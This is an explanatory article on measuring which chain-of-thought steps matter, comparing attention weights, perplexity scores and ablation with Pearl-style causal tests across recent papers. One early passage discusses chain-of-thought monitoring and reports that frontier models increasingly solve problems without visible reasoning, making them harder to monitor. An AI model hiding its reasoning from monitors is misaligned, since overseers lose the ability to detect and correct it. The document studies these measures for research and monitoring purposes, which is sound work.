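# Measuring which reasoning steps matter: attention, likelihood and ablation compared with causal tests

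## Reasoning steps and what it means for one to matter

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or a trace, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of words. Some sentences carry out the calculation that the answer depends on, while others restate the question, re-check a sum that was already right, or propose a plan that leads to no result. Reading the trace is an unreliable way to tell which sentences matter, so researchers try to measure it, but several common measures may not capture what their users want to know.

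### How a trace comes about

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the whole text so far, question and reasoning together, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a trace w₁, …, wₙ for a question q is therefore a product:

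P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Because the model samples each token at random, a second run on the same question usually gives a different trace. The model takes every earlier token as input, so a sentence can affect the answer long after it was written, either directly or through the sentences it led to. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) say in *Thought Anchors* that traces are hard to analyze because each token depends on all earlier ones. Their traces, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on ten challenging mathematics questions, averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

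A step is whatever unit the researcher divides the trace into. Bogdan and colleagues use sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine two reasoning moves. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits the trace at blank lines, which gives dozens to more than a hundred steps per response from small Qwen3 models in ordinary mode, and hundreds to over a thousand in the extended "thinking" mode. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the units and also treats parts of the question as units. The choice of unit affects the results. A paragraph that contains both a plan and a calculation gets a single score, and a calculation spread over four sentences may get four low scores if the model can reconstruct any one of them from the other three.

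### Why anyone wants to know

One reason to identify the steps that matter is that long traces take computing time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that surplus steps can also hurt performance, a problem known as overthinking. They prune traces and use the short versions as examples or training data. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, look for a small set of steps from which the model still reaches the right answer.

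Training is another reason to measure which steps matter, because a reward for a correct final answer does not show which of two hundred steps led to it. Developers therefore use process reward models, which score a trace step by step. Du and colleagues note that these practices assume the text of a step carries information about its role.

Whether written reasoning steps matter also bears on safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended research and investment in monitoring models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. In almost every setting that OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* covers, a monitor that sees the reasoning does substantially better than one that sees only actions and final outputs. Such a monitor depends on the written steps being related to what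 the model does next. Even then, measures on text cover only part of the computation, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

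### The charge against the usual measures

Yu and colleagues object that existing pruning methods rely mostly on "correlation-based metrics", such as attention weights, likelihood scores and ablation accuracy. Attention weights determine how much the information from each earlier token contributes when a model computes a token. A likelihood score measures the probability the model assigned to a piece of text. Ablation accuracy is the share of right answers that stay right when someone removes a step. Yu and colleagues write that such metrics "may misleadingly associate frequent or prominent steps with correctness" without checking their causal impact.

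They support the sentence with a citation but no experiment, and the citation does not help much. In *Cause and Effect*, Ashwani, Hegde and colleagues (2024) propose a system that helps language models answer questions about causes, and test it on collections of such questions. How well a model reasons about rain and flooded streets has little bearing on whether an attention weight identifies the steps that produced an answer. The charge may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

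It also groups together methods that differ in kind. Attention weights and likelihoods, in their plain form, are read from a run that the researcher has not altered. Ablation is an intervention, because the researcher changes the trace and observes what happens next. Its results are therefore not merely correlational, though it can still measure the wrong thing, since a trace with a part missing may be text the model would never have written. Wei and colleagues also blur this distinction. They say that perturbation-based methods in general "measure correlations" with the output, yet their own method removes units from a trace one at a time, and they call those removals interventions.

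### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Yu and colleagues build on *Causality* (2009), a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's vocabulary is useful here because it distinguishes three levels of question.

At the level of association, one only observes traces, without intervening on them. The quantity of interest is P(correct | step), the fraction of traces containing a certain step that end in a correct answer.

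At the level of intervention, we set the step ourselves, regardless of what the model would have written, and let the model continue from there. Pearl writes the resulting probability of a correct answer as P(correct | do(step)). The do-operator removes the influence of the usual causes on the step, so a shared cause cannot explain a link between the step and the answer.

A counterfactual question is about a single run that has already finished. If the trace contained the step and reached the right answer, the question is whether that same run would have reached it without the step. Answering this requires keeping everything else about the run as it was, including the randomness in sampling. Evidence from one level is not in general enough to answer questions at the next, and an invented example shows how much the answers at the two lower levels can differ.

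Suppose a model is given 1,000 problems, 500 easy and 500 hard. It writes a "let me check" step in 80% of its traces on easy problems and 20% of its traces on hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it writes the step.

| | Traces with the step | Traces without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 360 of 400 correct (90%) | 90 of 100 correct (90%) |
| Hard problems | 30 of 100 correct (30%) | 120 of 400 correct (30%) |
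| All problems | 390 of 500 correct (78%) | 210 of 500 correct (42%) |

Difficulty produces the entire 36-point gap in the bottom row. It is a confounder, a common cause of both the step and the outcome. A researcher who looks only at that row may wrongly conclude that checking helps. Adding the step to every trace would give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% correct, and removing it from every trace would also give 60%, so the effect of the step is zero.

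Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model checks its work in 20% of easy traces and 80% of hard ones. Suppose also that checking raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy problems and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. Traces with the step are then 51% correct, and traces without it are 78% correct. The step appears to lower accuracy by 27 points, although adding it to every trace rather than none would raise accuracy from 60% to 67.5%.

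Experimenters on language models can avoid confounding in a way that doctors studying patients mostly cannot. Wei and colleagues describe a trace as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. In their general form, the equation for unit t is yₜ = Fₜ(x, y₍<t₎, u), where x is the question, y₍<t₎ is the units already written and u is outside input, such as the randomness of sampling. Once the question and the text so far are fixed, only fresh randomness determines whether the model writes the step next. Continuations from the same point therefore share their difficulty, their earlier mistakes and everything else that could confound the comparison, so the difference in outcomes between those with the step and those without it estimates the effect of an intervention. Comparisons that pool traces from many problems can still be confounded,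 because those traces can differ in all these factors.

Attention weights and likelihoods describe a single run in which nothing was varied, so they don't by themselves show what effect a step has. A single attention weight is not even a correlation. It becomes evidence of importance when someone assumes, or shows over many steps, that steps with high weights tend to have large effects.

### Effects in a three-step trace

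Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80, plus 6?" and the model writes:

- s₁: "10% of 80 is 8, and 5% is 4."
- s₂: "So 15% of 80 is 12."
- s₃: "12 plus 6 is 18."

Measuring the effect of s₁ means comparing it with an alternative. Here the alternative, s₁′, contains a mistake: "10% of 80 is 8, and 5% is 5." The figures below are again invented.

The total effect includes any changes in the later steps. Of 100 rollouts (complete continuations) that start after s₁, 96 end in 18. Of 100 that start after s₁′, only 40 do, because the model more often carries the error forward to 13 and then 19, though it sometimes corrects it. The total effect is therefore 56 percentage points.

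The direct effect holds the later steps fixed. Leave s₂ and s₃ exactly as they stand, put s₁′ in front of them, and ask for the answer. The model has "12 plus 6 is 18" in its input and answers 18 in, say, 95 cases of 100, so the direct effect is a single point. In do-notation:

- Total effect: P(18 | do(s₁)) − P(18 | do(s₁′))
- Direct effect: P(18 | do(s₁, s₂, s₃)) − P(18 | do(s₁′, s₂, s₃))

One researcher can report that s₁ hardly matters and another that it matters a great deal, and both can be right if the first measures its direct effect and the second its total effect. A line that already states the answer, as s₃ does, pushes the direct effect of everything before it towards zero. Bogdan and colleagues measure total effects by resampling traces, and try to measure direct effects by blocking attention to a sentence.

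Necessity and sufficiency are counterfactual notions. The necessity of s₁ is the probability that a run which contained s₁ and ended in 18 would have ended elsewhere with s₁′ in its place. Its sufficiency runs the other way: given a run that contained s₁′ and missed 18, how probable is it that s₁ would have put it right? Writing A with a subscript for the answer under a given step:

- Necessity: P(A₍s₁′₎ ≠ 18 | s₁, A = 18)
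- Sufficiency: P(A₍s₁₎ = 18 | s₁′, A ≠ 18)

Rollouts only put bounds on necessity and sufficiency. They give two totals, 96 right answers after s₁ and 40 after s₁′, but don't show which runs would have changed if the other step had been used with the same random draws. At most 40 of the 96 successes could have survived the swap, so it would have spoiled at least 56. It can't have spoiled more than 60, because only 60 runs fail after s₁′. Necessity therefore lies between 56/96 and 60/96, or about 58% and 62.5%. By similar reasoning, sufficiency is at least 56/60, or about 93%. The bounds are narrow here, but they can be wide when a step has a weaker effect. Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" more loosely. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, use it for a comparison between two sets of rollouts, which belongs to the level of intervention in Pearl's scheme.

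A step can also be sufficient without being necessary. Step s₃ is trivially sufficient because it states the answer, but it is hardly necessary, because a model that has reached 12 can add 6 again. Nikankin and colleagues search for sufficient sets of steps. The sentence "The answer is 18" would pass any test of sufficiency on its own, so they remove steps that give the answer away and require the remaining text to be reasonably probable under the model. They also keep only the problems that the model fails at least four times out of five when it answers without reasoning. If the model has the answer before it starts reasoning, the answer may not depend on any step.

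The total effect also depends on which alternative step is used. If s₁′ had been "0.15 times 80 is 12", which uses a different method and makes no error, the total effect would have been close to zero. Substituting a corrupted step tests whether the model relies on what the original step states, while substituting another sensible step tests whether the model needed the original one in particular.

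### Importance for what?

So far the outcome has been the correct answer, which Yu and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues both use. It is the natural target for anyone who wants shorter traces or better training, but models often answer wrongly, and a step can also be decisive for a wrong answer.

If the model itself wrote s₁′ and then answered 19, the step's score would depend on the target. s₁′ cuts the chance of a correct answer from 96% to 40%, so it scores negatively when the target is correctness. When the target is the model's own answer, its score is strongly positive. If 55 of 100 rollouts end in 19 after s₁′ and only 1 does after s₁, s₁′ raises the chance of that answer by 54 percentage points. Du and colleagues define importance for both targets but mostly use the model's own answer, since that is the one relevant to faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects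 how the model got to its output. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses the same target and calls steps with a real effect on it "true-thinking" and steps with a minimal effect "decorative-thinking".

The probability of the model's final answer may jump at a certain step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cautiously interprets large jumps as marking when the answer becomes fixed. The step itself may not be important, because the model may well reach the same answer from the earlier steps if the trace is cut just before the jump.

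A step can also matter because it affects later steps, even if it doesn't change the answer. If the model had opened with "I will split 15% into 10% and 5%", that plan would have shaped both s₁ and s₂, but any other sound method would also have led to 18. Wei and colleagues criticise answer-level methods for missing this kind of influence. Their method estimates how much each unit raises or lowers the log probability of every later unit.

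The main approaches differ in what they replace the step with, what they do with the text after it, and which outcome they measure.

| Approach | In place of the step | Text after the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | an incorrect or corrupted variant | written anew | correct answer |
| Nikankin and colleagues | nothing | retained steps stay as written | correct answer |
| *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* | the same step with numbers shifted at random | none; the model answers at once | model's own answer |
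| Du and colleagues | the average continuation from that point | written anew | model's own answer, or the correct one |
| Bogdan and colleagues, resampling | a sentence of different meaning from the model | written anew | spread of final answers; later sentences |
| Wei and colleagues | nothing | stays as written | log probability of each later unit |

The right row depends on the use. Someone shortening traces can drop a plan that changed how the model reached its answer but not the answer itself. Someone assigning credit in training needs to know whether a step raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer, which can't be determined from how far the distribution of answers moved. Someone monitoring a model that has just done something harmful needs to know which steps led to that action, and the correct answer is irrelevant.

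## Attention weights as a measure of importance

Attention weights take almost no extra work to collect because the model computes them as it writes. A researcher can use them to score every step of a trace without sampling more text. They also seem to be a reasonable measure of importance, because each weight links a token to an earlier one that fed into it. But a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger influence, which also depends on what the weight multiplies and what later layers do with the result.

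### What an attention head computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it in a series of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's position to another's. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j up to and including i, and converts the results into weights:

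aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over all tokens l up to i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head reads from, and values determine what it takes from them. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers and 1,920 heads in total. For a trace of average length, it computes about 17 billion attention weights.

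A researcher who wants one number per step has to average most of this away, and there is more than one way to do it. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, a method for training models to reason more briefly, start from the final solution that the model writes after its reasoning. For a step sₖ and a given head, their score is

S(sₖ) = (1/|sₖ|) Σₘ Σₙ aₘₙ

where m runs over the tokens of the solution, n runs over the tokens of the step, and |sₖ| is the step's length in tokens. Bogdan and colleagues instead average the attention that a sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, take the largest weight that each token of a later step puts on any token of the earlier one, and average those maxima over tokens and heads.

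Choosing whether to sum or average the attention weights over a step's tokens can reverse a ranking. Suppose a 40-token step gets a weight of 0.005 on each token and a 4-token step gets 0.02 on each. The long step has the larger total, 0.2 against 0.08, but the short step's average is four times as high.

Averaging over heads also hides what individual heads attend to. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines an algebra problem on which a small reasoning model lost the constant term after writing that "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, the attention leading up to that statement fell mostly on nearby words. But one head in layer 16 put about five times as much weight on an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the two terms. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis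 because the case study includes no intervention on the earlier remark.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a second token whose value vector has length 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.07 to the head's output. The second adds one of length 0.2, which is nearly three times as long, even though the second token has a seventh of the weight.

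Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would fix this example, but the product would still not measure effect. Two large contributions cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

Some tokens attract weight because of their position. In all three models Zhang and colleagues examined, the answer tokens put a noticeable share of their attention on the marker that opens the text, which carries no information about the problem. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to put them somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Even a large weight on the sink adds almost nothing to the output if the sink's value vector is short. Zhang and colleagues also found heads in the earliest layers that spread their weight almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Such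 a head gives a long stretch of reasoning a high total weight because it is long.

Attention weights can also mislead because information moves between token positions. By the middle layers, the vector at a token's position contains information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced the vectors at selected tokens with vectors from a run that led to a different answer. Replacing the vector at the decisive reasoning token shifted the answer strongly in the earlier layers and less in the later ones. At about the depth where that effect faded, replacing the vectors at the last tokens before the answer began to affect it. The information had apparently moved there, so a head in a late layer could read it without attending to the step it came from.

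Attention from the answer back to a step also leaves out any influence the step has through later steps. In the percentage problem of the previous section, almost all of s₁'s effect on the answer was of this indirect kind.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued over several of these problems in 2019, using much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses it to label the text, for example as a positive or negative film review. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

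For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention's ranking of words with rankings from gradients, which show how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDB, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed considerably better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

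They then shuffled the attention weights at random, 100 times per text. This often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. A few words in those records are enough to identify the disease, and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

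These experiments changed only the attention weights, not the word vectors. If the recurrent network had already spread the signal "negative review" over most of the vectors, almost any weighted average would give the same result. The test therefore shows that the prediction did not depend on how attention was distributed, but not that the word "waste" was unimportant. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, that many irrelevant words can lower τ, and that the model itself might never produce the adversarial weights.

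Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead erased items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1, then checked whether the predicted label changed. Their main models put attention on the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, erasing the top-weighted sentence did not change the label, and neither did erasing a random one. In about 8% to 12%, only erasing the top sentence changed it, and in at most 3%, only erasing the random one did. High weight is thus some guide to impact, though usually no single sentence was decisive.

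Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the label changed, which should take fewer removals when the ranking is good. Attention usually beat a random order. But in every model with a network that mixes context into the word vectors, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Later summaries sometimes go further than these 2019 findings. Kadem and Zheng, for example, report that removing high-attention tokens "often had minimal impact" while removing low-attention ones could be catastrophic.

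Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately for each text do not describe any model. An average film review has 179 weights, which together have to reproduce only a single number, so the existence of alternatives is unsurprising.

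"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several checks, one of which was to force the attention weights to be uniform and retrain the model. On the two news datasets, performance hardly fell. On one of them, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960. These tasks therefore don't need attention and can't be used to test whether it explains a model's predictions. Another check used the learned weights in a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, that model scored 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform weights. The recurrent network's weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task.

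Wiegreffe and Pinter also succeeded in training complete models to give the original predictions with different attention. On IMDB, such a model matched the original's performance with clearly different weights, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a faithful one reflects what the prediction actually depended on. Attention may provide plausible explanations, but Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest about faithfulness, which is what matters for reasoning steps.

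### What carries over to current models

The correlations do not carry over. The 2019 classifiers had one or two attention layers, the last of which fed directly into the classification layer, and they mostly chose among a few labels. Serrano and Smith warn that models with many heads, or with attention between all the tokens of a text, could behave differently.

The mixing of information does carry over, and it is probably worse in a transformer, where every layer mixes the vectors again. In a language model, a token can draw only on what came before it, so information moves from earlier steps into later ones. One would therefore expect attention to favor steps that restate or collect earlier results over the steps that produced them.

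Before interpreting a head's attention weights, a researcher can disable the head and see whether the model performs worse. This check is analogous to the one with uniform weights.

### Receiver heads in reasoning models

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads whose attention concentrates on a few sentences of a trace. For each head, they computed how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, as described above, and then the kurtosis of those scores, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A head whose scores are equal for 50 of 100 sentences and zero for the others has a kurtosis of 1. If only one sentence has a nonzero score, the kurtosis is about 98.

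Receiver heads are the attention heads with the highest kurtosis, averaged over 20 traces. In a test of whether this property is stable, heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated with their kurtosis on the other half at r = .67. The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads correlate at .45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

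Receiver heads put the most weight on sentences that make a plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and very little on calculations. This partly matches what Bogdan and colleagues found by resampling. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also had large effects on the final answer, but sentences that checked earlier work did not.

The direct comparison gave an average rank correlation of .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .17 to .30, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues correlated attention with a sentence's influence on later sentences more than four places away, not with its influence on the final answer.

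The correlation is also small in practical terms. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, the more attended of two randomly chosen sentences would have the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 18% of the top tenth of sentences by attention would also be in the top tenth by effect, compared with 10% by chance. A correlation this small can help choose which sentences to resample first when resampling all of them takes too much compute, but it is far too weak to justify deleting or rewarding an individual step. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, since the resampled effects are noisy estimates. When Bogdan and colleagues measured effects by masking attention to a sentence, those effects correlated with the resampled ones at only .20 across sentence pairs, so attention weights are not the only measure that correlates weakly with resampled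 effects.

Position may account for part of the .22. Late in a trace, attention is spread over more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. Late sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Position can also affect a sentence's influence, which would make position a confounder. In exploratory analyses, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this undermines their findings, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences.

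They also tested whether the model needs these heads, comparing them with other heads from the same layers. With all heads in place, the model's accuracy on 32 mathematics problems was 64.1%.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 disabled, the gap between the two kinds was significant (p = .02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, although showing this required disabling over a quarter of all heads. The experiment also does not directly test which sentences matter. A head can be useful to the model even if the answer does not depend on the most attended sentence in a given trace.

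### Attention scores in training and pruning

Developers have used attention scores anyway. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses them to choose the steps at which training branches into alternative continuations. Nie and colleagues use them to decide which steps to discourage, and they give more evidence than most that their scores identify useful steps.

They first looked for attention heads that distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. They took 300 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model finds easy, picked one correct trace for each, and had three large language models label the steps as essential or redundant. They kept only the steps on which all three agreed. They then counted, for each head, how often an essential step scored higher than a redundant one from the same trace. Most heads did no better than chance, but the best one got 95% of the pairs right, and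 the best head in a 7-billion-parameter model got 96%.

These figures show agreement with a reader's judgment of the text, not a causal effect. Nie and colleagues therefore added a removal test on harder competition problems. They took traces with a correct answer, deleted either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 30% of steps, and had the model write its solution from the rest. Deleting high-scoring steps reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting low-scoring steps had little effect. This is interventional evidence, but only for groups of steps and their effect on a solution written immediately. Steps that state the result would appear important in such a test whether or not they helped derive it.

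In training, the model samples several traces for each question, and each trace is rewarded for being correct and short. Normally, a trace that does better than the others becomes more probable as a whole, including its redundant steps. Nie and colleagues use attention scores from three heads to weaken this reinforcement for low-scoring steps. When a correct trace does worse than the others, typically because it is long, they don't penalize its high-scoring steps. The threshold between low and high scores is roughly the attention that an average token in the response receives, and they lower it on hard problems so that fewer steps count as redundant.

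In the main result, the smaller model gained 7.3 percentage points in accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks while its responses became 61% shorter. Nie and colleagues also trained on the same reward without attention scores, and that comparison is needed to see what attention contributed.

| | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
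| Before training | 54.5% | 8,005 | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| Reward for short, correct traces | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| Same reward with attention scores | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |

The whole gain in accuracy comes from the ordinary reward. Attention scores made the responses a further 23% shorter in the small model and 31% shorter in the large one, but lowered accuracy by about half a point. The shorter responses are useful, but they don't show that the scores correctly measured the importance of individual steps, because weakening the reinforcement of any steps may shorten traces. A run with the same scores shuffled among the steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

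Dong and Fan compare attention with random selection and with perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. They treat the reasoning steps as a network of pipes, with attention weights above 0.05 as capacities, and compute how much can flow from the question to the answer. A step's importance is the drop in flow when they remove it from the network. This has an advantage over using attention from the answer alone, because it also counts a step's indirect connections to the answer through later steps. However, they remove the step only from the network of attention weights and never run the model without it.

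The comparison used 70 correct traces with irrelevant steps inserted: empty summaries, distracted remarks, steps from other problems, and copies of steps in the wrong place. Up to 11 steps were then removed by each method, and the measure was how many of those were insertions. Scores based on attention between steps clearly beat random removal as the number of removals grew, and did better than perplexity overall. Removing the least surprising steps worked nearly as well as the attention scores on empty summaries, which are easy to predict.

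Dong and Fan chose this design because they could be sure that the inserted steps were irrelevant, whereas nobody had reliable labels for the original ones. However, it makes the task easier than the one a pruning method faces, because a remark from another problem stands out, while the surplus steps a model writes are about the right problem and often correct.

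## Likelihood, perplexity and entropy scores

Likelihood scores can take almost as little computation as attention scores, because they use probabilities the model already computes as it writes. They are also easier to interpret, because a probability near 1 means the model could predict the token from the preceding text. Several methods for shortening traces use these probabilities, often on the assumption that a predictable step adds little. But researchers use "likelihood score" for different quantities, which can rank the same steps in opposite orders.

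### Surprisal, entropy and changes in perplexity

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Averaging the surprisals over a step and taking the exponential gives the step's perplexity. For a step of T tokens, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the formula

PPL(s) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | C, x₍<t₎))

where C is the question and all earlier steps. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.684, the cube root of that is 0.881, and the perplexity is 1/0.881, or about 1.13. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token.

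Dong and Fan average 1/p over the tokens instead, which gives 1.14 here. But if the middle token had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 4.9 and their average 34. One improbable token can therefore determine how their score ranks a step.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it draws a token:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so the two usually rise and fall together, but they can differ greatly on a single token. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the surprisal is 6.6 bits if the model samples the unlikely token.

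Surprisal and entropy both come from a run that nobody has altered. The change in perplexity after a deletion does not. To compute it, a researcher deletes step s from the trace R and measures how well the model predicts some other text, such as the answer:

change = log PPL(answer | R without s) − log PPL(answer | R)

Here the likelihood is only the outcome of an intervention, so the complaint by Yu and colleagues that likelihood scores are correlational doesn't apply.

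### Perplexity after a deletion

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes SPIRIT, a method that removes the step whose absence leaves the lowest perplexity. One version shortens the worked examples in a prompt. It deletes the same step from every example, has the model answer some test questions, and measures the perplexity of what the model writes. The other shortens solutions used as training data and measures the perplexity of the shortened solution. When a deletion would leave a gap, a language model or a person can merge the step into a neighboring one.

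The justification for SPIRIT is a correlation between the perplexity of a model's responses and their accuracy. Cui and colleagues measured it by removing random steps from the worked examples for three kinds of mathematics problem. For LLaMA3-8B, the correlations were −0.69, −0.85 and −0.997. These are high, but each data point is a version of the prompt, not a single step, and the reported p-values are consistent with ten or fewer versions per task. If removing more steps made responses both less predictable and less accurate, the number of missing steps alone could produce the correlation, regardless of which steps were removed.

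The comparison with random removal is better evidence. The table gives accuracy with SPIRIT's choice of steps, without merging.

| Task and model | All steps | SPIRIT | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, 7 steps cut to 4: LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations, 7 steps cut to 4: LLaMA3-8B | 82.0% | 72.6% | 57.0% |
| Number bases, 12 steps cut to 9: LLaMA3.1-70B | 95.6% | 95.0% | 86.6% |
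| Number bases, 12 steps cut to 9: LLaMA3-8B | 62.4% | 59.4% | 52.4% |

SPIRIT clearly selects steps better than chance, but it selects the steps a worked example should show. This is different from identifying which steps of its own trace a model relies on. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 99.6% of the linear equations with no worked examples. It solved fewer when given examples with steps removed at random, presumably because it copied the gaps in them.

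The training version also beat random removal on two sets of math problems, and deleting the steps that SPIRIT rates most important did worse than random removal.

In *LIMOPro*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored steps by PIR, which is the change in log perplexity defined above, with the correct answer as the text to predict. They first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet divide traces into steps and, with the help of some fixed phrases, sort them into four types. The method prunes only verification, alternative methods and error correction, starting with the steps that have the lowest PIR. Steps that advance the solution are exempt, so the method never tests whether the model could do without a calculation. These exempt steps make up 60% to 71% of the tokens in the three datasets.

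Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the pruned traces. On one dataset of 1,000 traces, they compared PIR with SPIRIT and with random removal of the same three types of step. These are the results on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training traces | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 37.9% | 6,646 |
| Pruned by SPIRIT | 37.1% | 4,906 |
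| Checks, alternatives and corrections removed at random | 36.7% | 4,807 |
| Pruned by PIR | 42.1% | 4,716 |

Each of the three kinds of pruning removed only about 4% of the training text and shortened the responses by more than a quarter, so the shortening doesn't depend on PIR. Pruning by PIR does seem to give higher accuracy than random removal, but its 5.4-point lead comes from 13 more correct responses out of 240, with eight responses per problem. The lead was smaller on two other tests, at 1.8 and 3.5 points.

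### Pruning what the model could predict

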